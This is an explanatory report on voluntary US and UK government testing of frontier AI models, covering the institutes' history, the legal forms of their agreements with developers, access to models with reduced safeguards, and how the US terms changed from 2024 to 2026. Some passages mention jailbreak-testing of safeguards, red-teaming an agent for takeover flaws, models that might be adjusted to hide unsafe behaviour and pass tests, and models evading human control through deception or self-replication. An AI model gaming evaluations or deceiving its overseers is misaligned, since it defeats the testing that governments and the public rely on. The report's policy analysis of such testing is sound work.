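# Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models: the US Commerce Department's agreements compared with earlier safety-institute arrangements

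## What is a voluntary AI evaluation agreement, and who signs one?

A voluntary AI evaluation agreement is an arrangement in which a company that develops advanced AI gives a government body access to a model for testing, often before the public can use it. Government specialists test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then report to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. No law in the United States or the United Kingdom requires a company to take part.

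Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, signed the first American agreements of this kind in August 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set out how a new institute at NIST would receive major models before and after their release, and the institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the US testers had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

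The UK's own institute has agreements with many of the same companies. Other governments have signed looser agreements. For example, Japan's institute agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, as Japan AISI announced in *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025).

### The two bodies and their names

The US and UK bodies were each originally called an "AI Safety Institute", and both have since dropped the word "safety". The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in government. It remained part of NIST (NIST, 2025). It changed its name again after President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, which Compton (2026) reported on 29 September 2026 in *Trump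 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The UK body changed its name in February 2025 as part of a wider shift in the government's approach, which Meyer (2025) described in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

| Country | Name | Period | Parent department | Power to compel access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | Set up after a 2023 executive order; until June 2025 | Commerce, within NIST | None |
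| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | From June 2025 | Commerce, within NIST | None |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | In use by October 2026 | Commerce, within NIST | None |
| UK | AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 to February 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
| UK | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Since February 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since the July 2026 reorganisation | None |

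This report calls each body by the name it had at the time. The same US office appears as US AISI when it tested a model in 2024 and as CAISI when it signed with Microsoft in 2026. The British body's abbreviation did not change.

The last row has two departments because the UK government broke up its science and technology ministry in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the plan on 21 July. The government assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

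The last column is the same in every row. Lutnick stated the US position in May 2025, when he said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe and added "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The successor body has kept that position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations among the body's tasks.

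### What changes hands

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in December 2024, but it had long stopped being one by September 2026, when the frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can carry out steps of a cyberattack. Others look for security weaknesses. In July 2025, CAISI staff searched ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, for ways an attacker might take it over. They found two new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

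Pre-deployment access is an outside tester's use of a model before its developer releases it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test of o1 by US AISI and UK AISI before the model's release on 5 December 2024. In practice, a tester with early access may still do some of its work after release. CAISI saw ChatGPT Agent early and learned how the system fitted together, but it red-teamed the released product (tested it by playing the attacker).

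Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that monitors for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving answers its developer has forbidden. The US and UK governments tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic deployed them, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

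### Why a government wants more than the public gets

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but only together with its safeguards. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be blocked by a filter. The difference matters to a government trying to judge the danger, because somebody may find a way past the filter.

Developers can settle the question by giving testers a version without the filter. NIST says developers frequently give its testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. It also shared design documents and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI gave UK AISI similarly extensive access in 2025. It shared prototypes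 of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and it turned off the system that would normally ban suspicious accounts.

These privileges speed up the search for flaws but make the results harder to interpret. An expert who has the design documents and is exempt from bans may find a flaw that a real attacker would never reach. OpenAI makes this point about UK AISI's findings, and it is a fair one, though the company has an interest in making it.

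Testers who see a model before launch can report a weakness while the developer still has time to change the safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but by then the product is in use.

The British government gave a further reason when it founded its institute in 2023. It argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It added that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that ministers could not make good policy on a technology they did not understand. The claim about sensitive knowledge is strongest for weapons. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know what correct advice would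 look like, and some of that knowledge is classified. The claim is weaker for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic also pays members of the public to find them through bug bounties, and takes models to private evaluators such as the research organisation METR.

### Why a developer agrees

Companies usually say they sign to get government expertise. When Microsoft signed with CAISI and UK AISI in May 2026, it published *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which says that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by the two bodies and the agencies they work with. Over the spring and summer of 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes and others to retrained filters.

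This help seems to be free. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind, for example, creates no financial commitments on either side. But developers still have to spend staff time on the testing and reveal sensitive information. Anthropic kept daily channels open with the government testers during critical phases, and OpenAI built special configurations for them. Both companies let outsiders see the inner workings of systems that competitors would like to copy.

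Credibility is another reason to sign. OpenAI lists greater trust and wider adoption of its products among the benefits of outside testing, and Microsoft also mentions public confidence. When OpenAI first offered the US government early access in 2024, Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company earn trust, and that it would not want a rival to get one first. Schwartz also warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

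That warning bears on companies' wish to forestall regulation, a motive they seldom state outright. Lutnick's remarks came close to publicly offering voluntary testing in place of regulation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's view that federal experts should test the most capable models and that differing state laws would draw developers' resources away from safety. Lehane also asked for federal rules on independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. OpenAI objects to having many regulators rather than to regulation itself, and a federal testing programme that already works helps its case for a single federal one.

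Developers do not always agree to testing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested the previous version. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported concern inside the British government. The government's options depend on the kind of document the two sides had signed.

### Four legal forms

People use the word "agreement" for documents that are binding to very different degrees. The least binding is a public pledge, in which a company announces what it intends to do. Because there is no contract, nobody can sue a company that breaks its pledge, but the company risks bad publicity and the displeasure of officials. A recent example is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary pact that TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported after President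 Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Developers also publish their own pledges. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* includes testing by UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the company's practices.

Both parties sign a memorandum of understanding, but it is usually not enforceable in court. The British texts are the clearest examples. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) was signed by a cabinet minister and the company's chief executive, runs for 36 months and describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding". Most of it concerns public services and scientific research. Part of one sentence covers model testing, stating that Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not name the models or say how long before launch access should begin. A breach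 would be hard to identify, and the government could respond by protesting or withdrawing.

The same disclaimer appears in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Both refer to a separate partnership between the company and UK AISI, and both leave room for additional binding agreements, which could cover matters such as confidentiality. The Anthropic memorandum does not promise access to any particular model, so withholding Mythos 5.1 did not break it. The Cabinet Office's public response was mild, telling the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

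US AISI's 2024 agreements were also memoranda of understanding. When NIST announced the May 2026 deals, it called them only "agreements" and did not specify their legal form.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal. A US statute, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, lets federal laboratories use CRADAs to do joint research with outside partners. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not give its partner money. The partner may contribute any of these as well as money. The work must be a specified research effort that fits the laboratory's mission, and the agreement cannot be used to disguise a purchase.

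The secrecy rules are probably the main attraction for a company lending an unreleased model. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. It may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company, and this can include exempting them from freedom-of-information requests. As a result, the public may learn less about the findings.

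A CRADA binds both sides to its terms, and the remedies for a breach depend mainly on those terms. Section 3710a sets no penalty for a partner that stops cooperating. Its only specific remedy applies when a partner breaks a promise to make the resulting products substantially in the United States. The government can then, in exceptional cases, make the partner license the invention to others, which is of little use to an official who needs access to a model. In March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data held by several organisations. The agreement aims to find ways of evaluating AI while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

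A statutory duty differs from all of these because it does not need the developer's consent. A legislature decides which companies it covers, and those companies must comply or face legal penalties. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers, but the core duties that Lehane lists are to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, submit to independent audits. They do not include giving government testers access to a model. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in Britain, called for a law that would let a regulator compel access for testing and set conditions for a model's release.

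## How did the first AI safety institutes gain access to unreleased models?

Government testers first got access to unreleased models because politicians asked the heads of a few AI companies for it. The British prime minister secured the first promise of access in May 2023, and officials then spent months negotiating what it meant. The US government announced its first signed agreements in August 2024. Between those dates, governments and companies announced several other AI safety arrangements, but most did not give government testers access to a model.

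| Date | Arrangement | Companies | What it offered government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Promise to the UK prime minister | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Early or priority access, with the details unsettled |
| July and September 2023 | White House commitments | 15 companies | Shared information, but no models |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers of the largest models | Compulsory reports, but no models |
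| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Nine developers | Collaboration on testing, without specific promises |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Promises about companies' own risk management |
| August 2024 | First US agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Major new models, before and after release |

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Independent experts were to do part of the testing.

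In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to design their own red-teaming programmes, "drawing on independent domain experts", but did not promise to let the government test their models. The programmes had to give significant attention to dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves. The companies also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations and to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Officials could therefore expect to learn what a company had found, but could not check it on the model itself.

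The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Under the July rule, a company well behind OpenAI could have released new models for years without the commitments applying. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore covered any generative model more powerful than the best one its developer had already produced.

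Both groups of companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In September the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

### What Britain asked for

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked about the dangers of AI and got all three to promise his government access to their latest models before release. A new task force of officials, modelled on the government's COVID-19 vaccine unit, would test the models. It became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June Sunak told a technology conference that the companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

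Officials and the companies had agreed on that wording, but not on what "access" meant. It might mean receiving the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run or alter it. It might mean running the model on secure government computers, where testers could ask about classified subjects. Or it might only mean a link to a model on the company's own computers, where company staff could watch the testing.

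The UK government asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would invite the same demand from others, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. TIME reported that they came to believe that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them. A person close to the talks told the Financial Times that the companies were "not being obstructive" and had reasonable concerns, as quoted in Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

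Some researchers still feared that a company that could see the test questions might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the companies would not log the institute's tests and that individual testers would not have to identify themselves.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the AI summit that autumn, described this "logging-free access" to MPs on 8 November 2023, at a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He said developers would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. This protected the integrity of the tests and the government's secrets, since a well-informed question about a weapon can help someone trying to build one.

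Clifford also told MPs that testers should, at a minimum, get a model in every form that the public would get. Access to a chatbot would be enough if the company planned to offer nothing else. Testers would need to be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, if customers could do so, and they would need the weights if the company planned to publish them. Under this rule, the government could give up its request and still test models, but the rule did not account for what would happen if somebody stole the weights or broke through the safeguards. Testers later obtained versions without safeguards.

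### The Bletchley summit

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and nine developers discussed testing in a smaller session. The developers were the seven companies that had been at the White House in July, plus the French start-up Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI. China did not attend that session. Clifford said this was because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and intrusive testing required countries that had cooperated on security before.

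British officials described the outcome as a firm promise. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access". Six days later, Clifford told MPs that all nine developers had signed up to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks. He expected those models in 2024.

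The published statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Its participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models, but it does not commit any company to handing over a particular model, and it sets no deadline. It also gives each government a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine developers were American, so this role applied more to the US government than to the UK government, although the statement preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy their models.

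Clifford acknowledged to the committee that the agreement was not binding and that companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Access would depend on separate agreements, which raised difficult questions about commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Officials were still negotiating those agreements with the three companies that had made the original promise in May.

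At the same hearing, Clifford made a good argument for involving the state. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious rival in chatbots. Clifford expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next model early, because the company could not sell it during testing. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, added that companies should not be "marking their own homework".

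Ministers chose a voluntary agreement partly because it was quick. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* inquiry in December 2023 that a law would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months. She also said that every country would eventually have to legislate. Her timing argument was reasonable in 2023, but it could justify only a temporary arrangement. Three years later, the UK institute still had no power to compel access.

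### The dispute over British access

Sunak's government turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the time of the summit. By February 2024 some companies were losing patience with the institute and wanted to know how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily. People close to the companies stressed that the law did not oblige them to change or delay a product because of the tests, and urged the institute to work faster. China Daily also reported that the companies had agreed at Bletchley to potentially make changes if the institute found faults, but the published statement contains no such agreement.

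Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to the report on 28 May 2024 in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. They called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. They said a refusal would contravene the Bletchley agreement.

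The committee added the qualifier "if true", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It also asked for a list of the models the institute had tested before release, a summary of the findings, and an account of whether developers had made or declined to make changes. The technology department did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models companies had promised.

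The institute had some early access by then. TIME later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. Google released the model in February 2024, months before the MPs complained, but the public did not know about the test. The institute's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, covered only models that were already public.

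The AI Security Institute ran few early tests. In *Jade Leung*, a 2024 profile of the institute's chief technology officer, Perrigo reported that it had completed two, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published that November, the institute said that it had evaluated 16 models in all and had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said it could not publish every result because many contained sensitive material. In January 2025, TIME reported that the institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch, and named Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

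All three models came from the companies whose heads had met Sunak in May 2023. The public record suggests that the institute gained access through the direct negotiations and that the summit statement added little, although the other developers at Bletchley may have given models to the institute without public disclosure.

Whether any company broke its word depends on which version of the Bletchley agreement one accepts. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said developers had agreed that they "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". By that standard, a company broke its promise if it released a major new model without offering it to the institute. The published statement does not support that conclusion, because it does not commit companies to any particular test or to the British institute. A developer could fairly have argued that testing by its own government would satisfy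 the statement. However, the US institute had no access agreements until August 2024, so an American company could not have relied on one before then.

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, replied to the committee in January 2025. It said it was still working to secure agreements for testing before and after release, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. It also promised a law to put the institute on a statutory footing, though this too was meant to strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers.

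### Executive Order 14110

The US government had a legal power over developers that the British government lacked. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

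The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The full definition appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally without people labelling it
- has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
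- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The definition's examples of serious risk were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covered models even if their safeguards blocked the dangerous uses.

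Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own rules, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the calculations that computers perform during training. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

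Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, though no real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

Developers had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any testing they had done on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

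The order therefore required companies to report on their models but did not let government testers demand access to run their own tests. A company that had tested little would have had little to report. When the administration began to enforce the reporting requirement in January 2024, companies still had no common standard for their tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", but the companies' reports alone could not establish that.

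Voluntary testing could help fill the gap. The Commerce Department would learn from the reports who was training the largest models and what the developers had found. Testers in the same department could then ask to examine the models for themselves. A company also had less reason to withhold a model from a department that already held its test results. When the new institute at NIST signed its first agreements in August 2024, NIST said the evaluations would build on the executive order and the 2023 commitments.

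President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the reporting duty. Testing continued, and the institute's successor examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that July. Federal testers now depended on the companies for the models and for information about them.

### Cooperation between governments

The British institute had £100 million of public money, around ten times the American budget, according to TIME, and a head start in building tests, while the American institute belonged to the government with legal authority over most of the leading developers. In April 2024 they agreed to make their testing "interoperable", so each could work with the other's methods and results. By November they had carried out several joint exercises, and the US institute planned to work closely with its British partner when giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI.

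In May 2024, at a second summit hosted by the UK and South Korea in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. These promises were stronger than those the companies had made at Bletchley because they included a condition for stopping. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, and access for government testers was not among the main promises. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they would need regulation alongside them.

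In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the activist group PauseAI published the letter. The commitments gave the lawmakers no legal remedy for a suspected breach, so they relied mainly on publicity.

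By November 2024, ten governments or groups of governments had set up institutes or equivalent bodies, and they met that month in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members wanted to agree on how to measure and reduce AI risks, but joining did not give them access to any company's models. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

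### The first American agreements

On 29 August 2024, fifteen months after the meeting in Downing Street, the US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had already worked with the British institute, joined the White House commitments and publicly supported outside testing. The agreements therefore turned a general promise into an arrangement with a specific government body.

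The companies presented the deals as a source of expertise and a model for other countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute would help to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". Varghese quoted both in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* and noted that regulators were scrutinizing the companies. California's legislators were due to vote that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly.

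The bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill that week, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

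The timing suggests that the companies may have signed to make a state law look unnecessary. That is more plausible for OpenAI, which had opposed the bill a week earlier and argued that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models, than for Anthropic, which had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But OpenAI's deal was probably not a response to the final vote alone, because the company had publicly offered the US institute early access to its next model several weeks before the vote, and the British government's negotiations over access had taken many months.

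## What do the US Commerce Department's agreements cover, and how have their terms changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department in August 2024. By May 2026 the department had renegotiated both and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five let government staff test a company's models before and after release. The biggest change is in the stated reason for testing, which shifted from advancing the science of AI safety to understanding threats to national security and how American AI compared with foreign AI.

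Neither the department nor the companies appear to have published the agreements, so the two official announcements are the best evidence of the terms. NIST wrote both and chose what to mention, so a subject that appears only in the 2026 announcement may be a new term or something the testers had been doing since 2024.

### The two announcements side by side

The 2024 column below comes from NIST's original announcement, and the 2026 column comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

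| Subject | 29 August 2024 | 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; earlier partnerships renegotiated |
| Stated purpose | Research, testing and evaluation for AI safety | Assessing frontier AI capabilities and advancing AI security |
| Access before and after release | Both, for "major new models" | Both |
| Models with reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply them |
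| Risk areas | "A range of risk areas" | National security |
| Feedback to the developer | Suggested safety improvements | Shared information, leading to voluntary product improvements |
| Role of the UK institute | Close partner in giving feedback | Not mentioned |
| Other US agencies | Not mentioned | Their evaluators may take part |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Foreign competition | Not mentioned | Testing is to help the government understand it |

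### The new mandate of 2025

Most of these differences follow from decisions the Trump administration made in the summer of 2025. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI that June, he presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). National security nevertheless became CAISI's main focus. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes Lutnick's mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments than the previous one. Lutnick seems to have objected to regulating companies rather than to testing their models.

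NIST's current list of tasks for CAISI reflects that focus. Evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can measure today, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. It fits less easily with the possibility that a model might evade human control through deception, which President Biden's 2023 executive order listed among its serious risks. The examples do not rule out tests for that risk, but they give staff less reason to prioritise them.

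Two of the office's six tasks concern foreign technology. One is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and track how widely people adopt foreign ones. The other is to look for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). Another of the six is to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop and run evaluations.

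The office's last task, which has little to do with testing, is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same small staff therefore looks for faults in American companies' models and helps defend those companies against foreign rules.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, its strategy for staying ahead of other countries in AI. Most of the plan aims to remove obstacles to the industry, for example by speeding up permits for data centres, but it kept the testing programme. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, also titled *America’s AI Action Plan*, the Commerce Department was to keep working with frontier developers to understand national security risks, particularly the spread of chemical, biological,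 radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Tom's Hardware reported that the plan made CAISI part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and put it in charge of assessing models for national security risks. The plan gave CAISI no regulatory power, but it directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A bank regulator, for instance, might one day ask for test results on an AI system used by a bank.

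According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, the plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, ranging from research on AI security to voluntary standards and analysis of global competition. Examples in the notice include measuring how easily attackers can trick AI agents, assessing what models can do in chemistry and biology, and measuring foreign political bias in models. CAISI also planned "uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with help from AI. A year later, CAISI was still developing that method, and NIST was taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

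CAISI can do much of this work without any company's consent. For example, it has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. It needs agreements to test models that a company keeps on its own computers, especially unreleased ones.

The plan has no more legal force than the agreements. IFP points out that the plan's instructions to agencies are only recommendations, because they say "should" and never "shall". CAISI also had no permanent legal basis when the new agreements were announced. Companies could leave the programme, and a later administration could close it without congressional approval.

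### What stayed the same

Access changed least, because both announcements provide for testing before and after a model's release. The arrangement still includes joint research, and the developer still decides what to do about a finding. Tom's Hardware concluded that CAISI's core function had stayed largely the same despite the shift in rhetoric, and the announcements support that view.

NIST described the models slightly differently in 2024 and 2026. The 2024 text covers "major new models", without defining "major". The 2026 text refers simply to AI models "before they are publicly available", and NIST added that CAISI had evaluated advanced models that remained unreleased. The difference could matter for a model that a company uses internally for months before deciding whether to sell it. But the 2026 wording does not require a company to offer such a model for testing, and it could have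 offered one under the 2024 agreements too.

### What NIST dropped

The word "safety" was in the title of the 2024 announcement but appears nowhere in the text of the 2026 one. In 2024 the two sides were to study "capabilities and safety risks" and ways to reduce those risks, while in 2026 NIST described "targeted research" to advance AI security. The older wording could cover almost any harm a model might do, but the newer wording leaves it unclear whether CAISI would work on a danger with no obvious connection to national security, such as a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice.

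NIST also stopped presenting the evaluations as building on Biden's executive order and the White House commitments of 2023. Trump had revoked the order, so the 2026 agreements needed another basis, and NIST cited Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

The announcement also omitted the British institute, which in 2024 was to help with the feedback to developers, but CAISI had not stopped working with it. In September 2025, three months after the renaming, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with UK AISI, and NIST's list of CAISI news includes another joint project in 2026. The agreements may no longer include the partnership, or NIST may simply have left it out of a press release about American national security.

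### What NIST added

The most useful addition for a tester is the statement that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. However, this describes a practice that the agreements may not require, and "frequently" implies that developers sometimes don't follow it. On the public evidence, a company could give CAISI only the version of its next model with all its safeguards in place without breaking its agreement.

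Classified testing could make a larger difference, because testers' questions about weapons may contain secrets that company staff should not read. The 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments", but NIST did not explain where the model would run. In 2023, British officials hoped to run models on secure government computers, but the companies refused to give them the weights. The American agreements may have overcome that objection, or testing may take place in secure facilities that the companies control.

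CAISI's task list puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations, probably because other agencies lead the classified work. According to the 2026 announcement, evaluators from across government can take part, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. NIST said these experts "regularly provide feedback" but did not specify whether it goes only to CAISI or also to the developer. A company that signs with CAISI may therefore be opening its model to agencies beyond CAISI.
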